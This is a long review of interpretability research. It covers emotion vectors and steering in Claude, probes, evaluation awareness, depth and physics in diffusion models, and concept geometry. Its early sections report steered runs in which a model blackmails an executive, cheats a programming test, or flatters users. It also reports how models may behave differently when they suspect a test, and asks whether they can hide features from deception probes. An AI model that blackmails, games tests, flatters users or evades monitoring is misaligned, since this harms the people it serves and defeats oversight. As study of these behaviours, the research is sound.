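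Another experiment involved reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test in a way that defeats its purpose. The model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function takes about five times that limit for the longest list. But the numbers in each test list rise in equal steps, so a short formula gives the right total. In one steered run, the model's program checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so it would give wrong totals for many ordinary lists.

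The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model blackmailed the executive or cheated on this programming task. The steering vectors were 5% as long as a typical activation vector.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22 | 30 |
| towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, with steering vectors twice as long, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. It cheated about 65% of the time when steered away from "calm" and about 10% of the time when steered towards it.

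Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Weak steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering reduced it, because the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning then showed fewer moral reservations. These comparisons show that the choice of emotion matters, but they do not show how much steering with a vector unrelated to emotion would change the rate of blackmail.

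A lower rate of blackmail also does not necessarily mean that the model behaved less harmfully. With strong steering away from "calm", the model often told the whole company about the affair without threatening anybody, which did not count as blackmail.

Subtracting a fixed vector can make a slightly positive reading strongly negative, which adds false information, as setting the calculator's posterior to zero does. The zeros in the table therefore don't establish that the model needs some "desperate" activation before it will blackmail anyone. Unsteered runs are better evidence of what the model normally does. The researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" ones, even before the reply began. This supports the idea that the model uses these states without intervention,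 but six versions are few, and whatever made a scenario more desperate may also have encouraged blackmail in another way.

### Emotion without emotional words

Steering might work through the text the model writes. If the vector makes the model write frantic sentences, those sentences become part of the context, and a threat is then a natural continuation of the story. The blackmail runs fit this explanation quite well. When steered towards "desperate", the model wrote increasingly frantic reasoning before it decided to threaten the executive.

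The programming runs fit it less well. Steering away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters and an explicit question about whether the task called for cheating. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the example transcript reads as methodical and shows no visible emotion. This is the paper's best evidence against the view that the vectors only set the tone of the text. Someone who read only the transcript would therefore miss the influence of the steering.

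The vectors also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user claimed to have painted events before they happened, the unsteered model suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a dated, sealed painting. The model called the paintings a profound gift when steered towards "loving", but swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist when steered away from "calm".

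The "calm" vector reduces blackmail and cheating but increases flattery. This pattern is easier to explain if the vector represents something like calmness than if it controls good behaviour in general. Still, the predictions are much less precise than in Othello. Nobody can say in advance how often a calm assistant would flatter people, and almost any change in behaviour can seem to suit some emotion after the fact.

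### Replications in other models

Anthropic has an interest in how people see its model, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments directly because the weights of Sonnet 4.5 are private. The findings about blackmail and cheating are unflattering, so the paper is unlikely to be simple promotion. But outsiders still need to check the many choices involved in making and testing the vectors.

Most replications have concentrated on how the vectors are arranged. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues found the directions along which the 171 vectors varied most. Positions along the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence, and positions along the second with arousal.

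In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated this part of the study on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, using the version that had been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and followed the published procedure wherever it was specific enough. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller chat models, each on its own stories and the other's. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

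| Model tested | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The results in the last four rows are somewhat inflated, because each is the best from any layer. Even so, valence clearly replicates, but arousal does not replicate reliably. Hollowell found arousal only with all 171 emotions and in late layers, so he does not count it as replicated despite the high correlation. In the smaller models, it depended heavily on the source of the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, which would make arousal partly a property of the stories and not only of the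 model processing them.

The depth at which valence appeared also varied. In Apertus, it appeared only in the second half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, the correlation with valence peaked about 38% of the way through and had almost vanished two layers later. The overall arrangement of the emotions remained similar, so the model probably still represented valence, but no longer along its main direction of variation.

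As a baseline, Hollowell also measured how much of the pattern was present before the first layer, where a token's representation does not yet depend on the surrounding text. The correlation was already 0.48 with valence and 0.18 with arousal, which shows that much of the map of emotions comes from the words themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this and present the map mainly as a sanity check. The tests with changed doses and negated emotions are better evidence that the model infers an emotion from context.

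Another of Hollowell's checks makes individual vectors harder to interpret. At least 52% of them responded most strongly to a token with no conceptual content of its own. In documents that contained the emotion word, the strongest response was on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors may also respond to irrelevant features of text. But models may also gather information about a passage at neutral tokens, and earlier research found summaries of sentiment at punctuation marks.

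*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared vectors for 21 emotions in twelve models with one to eight billion parameters. Hollowell cites it as showing that implementation choices can reduce the agreement between studies almost to zero. This makes the success of his own replication more impressive, because he took choices from the original study and did not adjust them to make Gemma agree with Claude.

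There is less outside evidence about what the vectors do. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, reports that the vectors' response to changing numbers and their correlation with preferences also appear in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In informal experiments, steering towards positive emotions increased sycophancy in both Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. Hollowell did not test steering in his study, and van der Ben and colleagues leave it to future work. The evidence for the effects on blackmail and cheating therefore relies much more heavily on Anthropic's own experiments than the evidence for the map of emotions does.

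### Told to think about aquariums

Emotional steering can change behaviour without showing in the wording. A feature can also be present in the activations without changing the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked several Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and in a second version told them not to think about the word.

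To obtain a vector for each word, he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then measured how closely the activations matched this vector while the model wrote the sentence. The match was stronger when the model had been told to think about the word than when it had been told not to, but even in the second case it was usually above the baseline. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as the instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a much smaller difference, or none.

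In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the study, the trace returned to baseline by the last layer and had practically no effect on the sentence. This resembles the lookup table with a calculator attached. A probe could correctly detect "aquariums" in the activations, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model was about to write about fish.

Lindsey suggests that a mechanism simpler than private thought could explain this. Some attention heads probably copy a little of almost everything from earlier tokens. An instruction to think about a word may mark it as worth more attention, so the heads copy more of it to the tokens that follow. The model could have learned this from ordinary requests to write about a topic. Lindsey offers the idea as speculation and did not trace the heads involved.

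Replications in 2026 fit this explanation. One found the effect in all 14 open models it tested, which ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. A mechanism present in even the smallest models is unlikely to require sophisticated monitoring of the model's own states, although this replication did not examine the attention heads either.

A separate replication on Gemma 3 27B found that the trace was strongest on tokens such as "the" and "of", after which the word could plausibly appear. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", for example, "blood" would fit after "watched the" but not after "sunset". The trace may therefore partly reflect preparation to write the word, though the model usually doesn't write it. When told to think about the word, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 attempts, mostly because it added the word,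 compared with only 4 when told not to think about it.

The size of the effect depended on how it was measured. The kind of vector Lindsey used showed only a small difference in Gemma, well within the spread for unrelated words. The researcher also used a second network that describes activations in ordinary language, and had a language model score how clearly each description referred to the word. The average score out of 100 was 54 with the instruction to think about the word and 1 with the instruction not to. A weak reading from one probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is nearly absent.

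These results raise the question of whether a model could hide a feature from a probe on request. In one test, two Qwen3 models deliberately answered some questions wrongly while a probe measured signs of deception. Instructions to suppress those signs did not lower the probe's readings. A feature that the model needs for its answer may be much harder to suppress than the word in the copying task, which is irrelevant to the sentence and can be dropped without affecting the copy. The test covered only two models and one kind of task, so the question remains open.

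### Whether the situation is a test

A model that receives a strange set of company emails might infer that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Whether the model is being tested is a latent feature of the context, like a reviewer's mood, and details such as a convenient affair and a deadline in seven minutes are evidence of a test.

For the blackmail experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed too much evaluation awareness to ever blackmail anyone in the scenario. Anthropic's summary says only that the released model rarely does so. A low rate is reassuring if the model would also refrain in a situation it took to be real, but we can't tell that from the rate alone.

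Suppose one model would blackmail in 22% of the cases it took to be real and in none of those it took to be tests. If it takes the scenario to be a test 95% of the time, its overall rate will be

0.05 × 22% + 0.95 × 0% = 1.1%

A second model might blackmail in 1.1% of cases whatever it infers. The two would look the same in the test. If an intervention made both models treat every scenario as real, the first would rise to 22% and the second would stay at 1.1%. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 22%.)

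What a model writes about being tested is useful evidence, particularly if it comes before the model decides what to do. If the model doesn't mention being tested, that is much weaker evidence. Lindsey also added concept vectors to models' activations and asked whether they noticed anything. Even at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an added vector, they never reported detecting one. The rate may not apply to features a model infers naturally, since these vectors were added artificially, but the result shows that a model can fail to report something present in its activations.

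A probe could detect an inference that the model does not mention, but it needs a carefully chosen baseline, because test scenarios often differ from ordinary requests in length, style and subject, and the probe might be detecting those differences instead. A fairer comparison would use tests and real requests closely matched in wording, or change one detail to make a scenario less believable, as the Tylenol messages change one number.

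Suppressing the feature tests whether it affects behaviour, but an increase in misconduct would not be enough to show that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test. Steering away from "calm" or "nervous" also increased blackmail, and neither vector is about tests. A convincing experiment would compare suppressing the feature with steering by other vectors of the same size. It would also check that the model treats the scenario as real in other ways, such as by answering differently when asked whether the company exists.

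## Image generators

A generated picture of a street can look three-dimensional because the network computed which parts are near and which are far, or because it learned how streets usually look. Both processes may produce the same picture.

A diffusion model's context is the prompt and the partly denoised image. The latent features of this context include depth, the objects in the scene, the direction of the light and, in a video, how fast something is falling. No real scene lies behind them, so the network sets these features as much as it infers them, much as the calculator sets the mood of a review it writes from nothing. But with many common denoising methods, the prompt and the starting noise determine the finished picture exactly, so researchers can score a probe of early activations against the depth in that picture.

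Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Dissection* that a generator's later layers draw the picture from the activations, so the activations must contain enough information to work out which objects are visible. Finding that information is therefore unsurprising. It is less obvious whether the information has a simple form, and whether the network uses it in that form.

### Trees, doors and tables

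Bau and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. In a GAN, one network turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. A second network learns to tell these pictures from photographs, and the first learns to make pictures that the second classifies as photographs. The GANs they studied took no prompt, and each generated only one kind of scene, such as churches or dining rooms, so the random numbers were the whole context.

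Each unit in a middle layer produces a coarse map of activations across the picture. The researchers marked the area where a unit's activation was high and used another network to outline the objects in the finished picture. They scored the match by dividing the overlap between the two areas by the total area the two covered. One unit in the dining-room network scored 0.34 for tables, which means about half of each area would lie inside the other if the two were the same size. The tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle, so the unit did not just respond to one texture. In a network that drew living rooms, units that matched objects were common in layers 4 to 7, while from layer 10 onwards most units matched materials, edges or colours.

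To test what the units do, Bau and colleagues forced sets of them on or off and measured

effect = E[amount of the object, units on] − E[amount of the object, units off]

where E averages over pictures and places in them. Turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. The researchers suggest that the network had learned that a conference room must have chairs. A duller possibility is that more than 20 units draw tables and chairs, since 31 units in the dining-room network matched tables or parts of them.

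When Bau and colleagues turned on 20 "door" units at one spot on a church, a door appeared that suited the building in size, orientation and style. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The later layers must combine the signal for a door with information about its surroundings, much as the later layers of Othello-GPT combined an edited square with the rest of the board. The researchers could not say how the network suppresses a door in the sky.

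They also found 20 units that were active where pictures had visible defects. People judged the picture more realistic with those units off in 72.4% of comparisons. With 20 random units off, the figure was 49.9%, so the improvement depended on which units were turned off.

### Depth before the picture is visible

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a representation of depth in an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model whose training data had no depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after discarding corrupted pictures, flat comic art and other unsuitable cases. Generated scenes have no physical distances to measure, so the researchers took their labels from two other networks, one that estimates relative depth from a single picture and one that outlines the most eye-catching object.

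They trained linear probes on 246 of the pictures and tested them on the other 371. They used the Dice score for the object, which is twice the overlap of two areas divided by the sum of the areas, so 1 is a perfect match. They used the root-mean-square error for depth, which is lower for better predictions. They also probed an untrained copy of the denoising network, and the separate network that converts between pictures and the compressed encoding that Stable Diffusion works on.

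| Activations probed | Object, step 5 | Object, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| compression network | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| untrained denoising network | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

By step 5, the probes of the denoising network were almost as good as they would get, although the partly cleaned picture still looked like noise to a person. In one example, a hotel room, the depth-estimating network failed on the partly cleaned picture until step 11. But that network was trained on ordinary photographs, so its failure does not show that the noisy picture lacked usable information about depth.

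Chen and colleagues then shifted the outline of the foreground object by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. During the first five steps, they edited the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. The median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object was 0.69 in the new picture and 0.46 in the original. A similar edit to the depth map during the first three steps lowered the median depth error from 1.02 to 0.63.

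This is good evidence that the early activations control the layout of the picture. It is weaker evidence about depth itself, because the edit moved the whole depth map across the picture without making anything nearer or farther. Chen and colleagues did change an object's distance in a few handmade examples. They inserted a copy of an object into the depth map and gradually moved it back, and a second object appeared in the picture and receded. They had shrunk the copy to keep the perspective right, so its smaller size does not show that the network can compute perspective. In some of these pictures the change also produced a blur that added to the impression of distance, which is more telling because a depth map does not specify blur.

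A probe can find only features that someone has labeled, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses them to follow concepts through the steps of generation, which earlier work on a single-step generator could not do. *CASL* (2026) fits a linear map between some of these directions and named concepts, then changes the activations along those directions to check the effect on the picture. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one set of directions for several layers and all the steps, because separate sets make it hard to tell whether two layers contain the same feature. Edits along such directions have the same limits as steering in language models.

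### Physics inside video models

Video diffusion models have to handle motion as well as layout. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations of such models distinguish possible events from impossible ones. They used two benchmarks of short clips that pair each possible clip with an impossible counterpart.

To obtain activations for an existing clip, they ran the generation process backwards. The models they studied generate a video in small steps:

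next state = current state + step size × v(current state, time)

The state is the partly formed video in compressed form, and v is a direction of change that the network computes. Subtracting such steps from a finished clip leads back to noise from which the model would generate roughly the same clip. Esmati and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations along the way. Probes of one model, Wan, classified clips correctly 81.27% of the time on average, compared with 71.36% for probes of one version of V-JEPA 2, a network that learns by predicting parts of videos. A linear probe of the compressed clip alone did no better than chance, and they concluded that the signal emerges inside the denoising network.

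*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) disputes both parts of this conclusion. When an object vanishes between two frames, some numbers in the compressed clip jump up if the object was light and down if it was dark. A weighted sum of these numbers may therefore cancel out over many clips, but the size of the jump does not. A linear probe given only the size of local changes between frames picked the impossible clip out of a pair 78% of the time on one of the two benchmarks. This figure is not comparable with 81.27%, because choosing between two clips is easier than judging one alone. But it is well above chance, so the compressed clip did contain the information. The result also suggests that a probe for "plausibility" may partly be detecting abrupt changes.

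The other objection concerns what a model "shows". At any step, a diffusion model's estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the finished sample:

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

Here xₜ is the noisy sample, ε̂ is the estimated noise, and ᾱₜ is a known number that rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise is removed. This preview is calculated from the network's activations and the noisy sample, so it cannot contain information that they lack. A probe of the activations may outperform a probe of the preview simply because the activations are easier to read.

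Ghorbani, who had set out to find hidden knowledge of physics, compared the two in models that generate human movement from a sentence. These models output joint positions, from which balance and falling speed can be computed exactly. Ghorbani used conditional probing with the preview as the baseline, tuned both probes equally carefully, and measured how much a layer's activations added to R², or to an equivalent score for yes-or-no features. Adding a layer gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body was in the air. The clear exception was the rate at which a jumping body falls, for which the layers of one type of model added about 0.08 a fifth of the way through generation. This gain faded as the preview improved, and in another type of model it was small and unreliable.

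These results are compatible with the claim that the models represent balance. A fifth of the way through generation, a probe could already predict the balance of the finished movement with an R² of 0.84. But the results count against the stronger claim that generators contain correct physics that their output fails to express. In 9% to 18% of the samples the body floated above the ground, and in one example the preview already floated in the same place as the finished movement.

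The same question applies to the hotel room in Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues ran the depth-estimating network on the noisy picture rather than the preview, and the preview might have shown the layout as early as the activations did. This doesn't affect the results of their edits, which tested what the activations do, not whether they contain the layout before the picture shows it.

### Errors of perspective and shadow

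*Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023) describes three classifiers that try to identify generated pictures from their geometry. One receives only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only line segments, and the third only a map of the local perspective. None receives the pixels, so if they succeed, the geometry of generated pictures must differ systematically from that of photographs. This difference may not be a mistake, since generated pictures might just show certain viewpoints more often. Lines that should meet at one vanishing point but do not are more direct evidence of an error. *ControlVP* (2025) provides a dataset of these inconsistencies and a method of correcting them, so generators were evidently still making such errors in late 2025. It is unclear how often the best generators of 2026 make them.

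A network could represent depth quite well and still get perspective wrong. Suppose a camera looks down the middle of a straight corridor, with a wall 2 metres away on either side. A point X metres to the right and Z metres ahead appears

f · X / Z

pixels to the right of the picture's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 512, the foot of the right wall is 102 pixels from the centre at a distance of 10 metres and 51 pixels at 20 metres. It approaches the centre as the distance grows, and the foot of the left wall should do the same from the other side.

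Suppose that beyond 5 metres the network draws the left wall shifted 10 centimetres further right for every metre of distance. The foot of that wall then points towards a vanishing point 51 pixels to the right of the centre, so the two walls have different vanishing points and the corridor is wrong. Both walls still recede, though, and up to 15 metres away no part of the left wall is more than 34 pixels from where it should be. One of the most accurate depth probes for Stable Diffusion produced a map of 16 × 16 values, each covering a square of 32 × 32 pixels. A map that coarse could be nearly right everywhere and still not show the error.

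The labels in that experiment also gave only relative depth. A network can rank near and far correctly within each part of a picture without making lines in distant parts agree, as perspective requires. Shadows also depend on the position of the light, which depth does not determine. Chen and colleagues suggest lighting as a subject for later research. Depth probes can therefore be accurate even when the network draws crooked corridors, but no experiment described here shows that a failure to represent perspective or lighting causes the errors.

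### Beyond the training range

Video models have a similar problem with motion. Kang and colleagues tested them with clips from a simple two-dimensional simulator, controlling mass, size and initial speed. According to Esmati and colleagues' summary of this study and a 2026 evaluation, larger models still failed to extend basic mechanics beyond their training range and instead imitated the nearest training example. For instance, a model trained on balls moving at up to 4 metres per second might slow a ball that starts at 6.

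Newer commercial models can be convincing on familiar scenes. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generated a basketball bouncing down a staircase in keeping with gravity and conservation of momentum. Bouncing balls are common in videos, however, so the example does not test whether the model can generalise beyond its training data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video generators capture statistical regularities correlated with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

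According to *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), it is often unclear whether an apple in a generated video falls because the model represents the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall. Ghorbani compared samples that shared a prompt, so the prompt cannot explain any differences between them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In all these cases, researchers have to infer how a network is organised without knowing what the alternatives would look like. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture.

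Each network produces only one picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input pixel, and is not one sample among many. The activation of each internal unit can be plotted as a picture in the same way.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from each set of 15. The program then mutated and recombined the networks that generated them. After many generations, one line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights (the constants on its connections) and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. It learned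 to draw a skull that looks identical to the first.

The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the picture does not become symmetric until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Most of these changes preserve the symmetry. The wink breaks it but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing any single weight smears or distorts the skull with no recognisable meaning.

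A simple function, adapted from an example in a follow-up study, shows how this can happen. Both of these formulas give y = |x| when k, a and b are all 1:

- shared: y = k · |x|
- separate: y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

At x = 2 and x = −2, each formula gives 2. Raising k to 1.5 gives 3 on both sides, whereas raising a to 1.5 gives 3 on the right and leaves 2 on the left. The shared formula uses one weight for both sides, so it stays symmetric when that weight changes. The separate formula is symmetric only because its two weights happen to be equal. Kumar and colleagues call the shared kind of organisation a unified factored representation. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one regularity into several pieces and mixes them with unrelated features.

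The difference remained when the researchers looked at combinations of units and when they changed many weights together in random directions. They ran these tests because the trained network could be just as tidily organised, with that organisation spread across many units. They also published all the single-weight changes, so readers can check that the printed examples are typical.

The comparison is less fair as a test of evolution against gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures that led to other interesting pictures, which favoured networks that still produce interesting pictures when altered, while the trained network was trained only to match pixels. The skull was also a picture that a tidy network had already drawn. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the trained network's disorganisation. In an earlier study, the evolutionary algorithm behind Picbreeder produced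 more bloated networks when it had a fixed picture as its target. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) argues that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity.

Still, one pair is enough to show that output does not determine representation. Block used an impossibly large table to make this point about conversation, but this pair consists of two small networks with the same layout.

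### What the difference does when training continues

The follow-up study, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), tested whether the internal difference has practical effects. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original comparison, retrained each kind of network on only the part of the skull around the mouth, first towards an open mouth and then back to the original. After each of 30 such cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture.

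The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the conventionally trained network gradually decayed, even though the researchers had searched for the layout and training settings that made conventional networks most resistant. The one weight that opens the mouth was not among those that changed most, so the evolved network did not succeed just by moving that weight. When the target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks deteriorated badly. Adding spare units to the evolved networks also made them forget more, apparently because retraining used the new units in ways that did not follow the existing organisation.

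The two networks therefore gave the same outputs until someone changed their weights, either directly or through further training. The mood calculator and the lookup table differed on longer reviews, but the picture contains no unfamiliar pixels on which to test these networks.

### From one skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are fractured in the same way. They cite the local rules in Othello-GPT and some simple tests of their own. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape. The researchers infer that the generator has separate procedures for the two kinds of hand.

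The inference is weak. It rests on only a few trials, and ape hands may be harder to draw because photographs of them are rarer. More importantly, the skulls show that outputs are a poor guide to internal organisation, so a few inconsistent outputs cannot establish what is happening inside a large model. For the same reason, GPT-4's success at adding up chickens does not show that its arithmetic is unified. It may have one procedure for addition, or more separate procedures that together cover more cases.

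Large models also differ from these networks in ways that could matter. An image generator learns from an enormous number of pictures, and Kumar and colleagues accept that many examples of symmetric faces might lead a network to represent symmetry once, and that newer architectures might already help. Some GAN units produce suitable doors on different buildings, which suggests some sharing, but nobody has shown that those networks draw every door using the same mechanism. The skull comparison was possible because Picbreeder had supplied a well-organised counterpart to the trained network. Large models have no such counterpart, and Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that there is no general method for building one.

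## The dispute over what counts as a concept in a network

In the evolved skull network, separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, so it is easy to identify what represents each of them. In a large model, researchers disagree about what to look for. Some look for single units, while others look for directions in the activations, directions that a second network has learned, or curved regions. Each is a candidate for the carrier of a concept, the internal item that represents it. The carrier's content is a separate question, and might be a pattern of words or something in the world that the words describe.

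Researchers use "feature" both for a property of a text, such as an angry tone, and for the direction that responds to that property, which blurs the distinction. A report of an "anger feature" may establish only that a direction exists and that "anger" is a good summary of the texts that activate it. People can also agree about the carrier but disagree about the content. For example, one person could call the mood calculator's stored number a mood, and another could call it a word count.

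### Directions from pairs of words

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people mean at least three things by it:

- the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference for "woman" and "man";
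- a linear probe can read the concept from the activations;
- adding a vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They define a concept as anything that can vary in isolation, as when a sentence changes from French to English and keeps its meaning. Pairs of words that differ only in that respect specify the concept. At its last step, a language model has a vector λ(x) for the context x and a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and

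p(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

A concept such as gender has a linear representation among the output words if the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all others of this kind point in the same direction.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for gender and one for language:

| Word | γ |
|---|---|
| king | (−1, −1) |
| queen | (1, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) |
| reine | (1, 1) |

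For a context vector (a, b), the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi" are both 2a, so a linear probe for gender only has to read a. Adding (0.5, 0) to the context vector adds 1 to both log-odds. If a was 0, "queen" goes from 50% to 73% of the probability it shares with "king", while the odds of French against English stay the same. Park and colleagues prove that the three meanings are connected in this way for any concepts that have such representations and can vary independently of each other. They also found linear representations of various concepts in Llama 2.

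Many researchers still assume by default that networks represent concepts as linear directions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such directions as a recurring pattern across architectures and cites an argument that next-word prediction and gradient descent together favour them.

Training does not determine the angles between these directions. In the example, if every word vector (u, v) becomes (u + v, v) and every context vector (a, b) becomes (a, b − a), every product λ · γ stays the same, so the model makes exactly the same forecasts. But the directions for gender and language, which were at right angles, are now 45 degrees apart. Park and colleagues respond by choosing a way of measuring angles that makes freely varying concepts perpendicular. A right angle is then partly a convention and should not be treated as a discovery about how well the network separates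 two concepts.

A concept may not have a single direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector a network uses to write a feature can be almost perpendicular to the vector that reads it. For instance, a network might write a feature as (1, 10) and read it with (1, 0). This gives the correct reading of 1, but the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. If both vectors must have a length near 1, they point in nearly the same direction. Park and colleagues add that a probe for one concept can also detect concepts correlated with it. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might partly detect men. Both effects could explain why accurate probes sometimes make poor steering vectors.

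Park and colleagues also limit their definition by pairs to concepts with two values, and they assume that the value can be identified from the output word. This assumption holds for gender when the word is "queen," but not for a reviewer's mood when the word is "lovely."

### Rings and other curves

The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so arranging them along a line would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and the months too. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles for sums such as finding the day two days after Saturday. If neighbouring days are 360/7 (about 51) degrees apart, adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees, and the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

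Curves seem to be common. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared possible shapes for a range of concepts and found that the shapes were stable across model families and sizes, but that the context could reshape them. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the best direction for reading a model's estimate of an average turned as the average changed, so no single direction was best for the whole range.

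Part of the disagreement with the linear view is about definitions. A circle lies in a plane, so someone who allows a concept to have two dimensions can call that plane the concept's linear representation. *MAxBench* (2026) compares lines, flat subspaces and curves as competing ways to represent concepts. It notes that current methods for fitting curves work only for concepts with ordered values, such as days or years, so the comparison does not yet extend to concepts like animals.

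The descriptions make different predictions about the points between the days. On a ring of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. A straight line between them passes within 0.22 of the centre, where the activation would barely indicate any day, while the arc passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. If the network treats the ring as one continuous variable, its answers should go through the days in order as an activation is moved along the arc. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports such interventions for several concepts, including colour and temperature, and the outputs changed smoothly and predictably. Temperature is a better test than weekdays, because an intermediate answer such as "mild" would be hard to get by mixing "cold" and "hot", whereas any mixture of "Monday" and "Tuesday" would produce a gradual shift of probability from one to the other.

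Researchers can push activations into the gaps between days, but ordinary text may never put them there. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. It then subtracted the average of the seven versions to remove any effect of the earlier text that was the same for every day. The earlier text mainly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically turn them into the gaps. A context that meant "late on Monday", for example, should have turned Monday's position towards Tuesday's.

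The 2024 paper reported that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. Both findings could be true, since later layers might process an intermediate position sensibly even if text seldom produces one. In that case, the network could use the continuous ring when given artificial activations, but would normally use only seven points on it.

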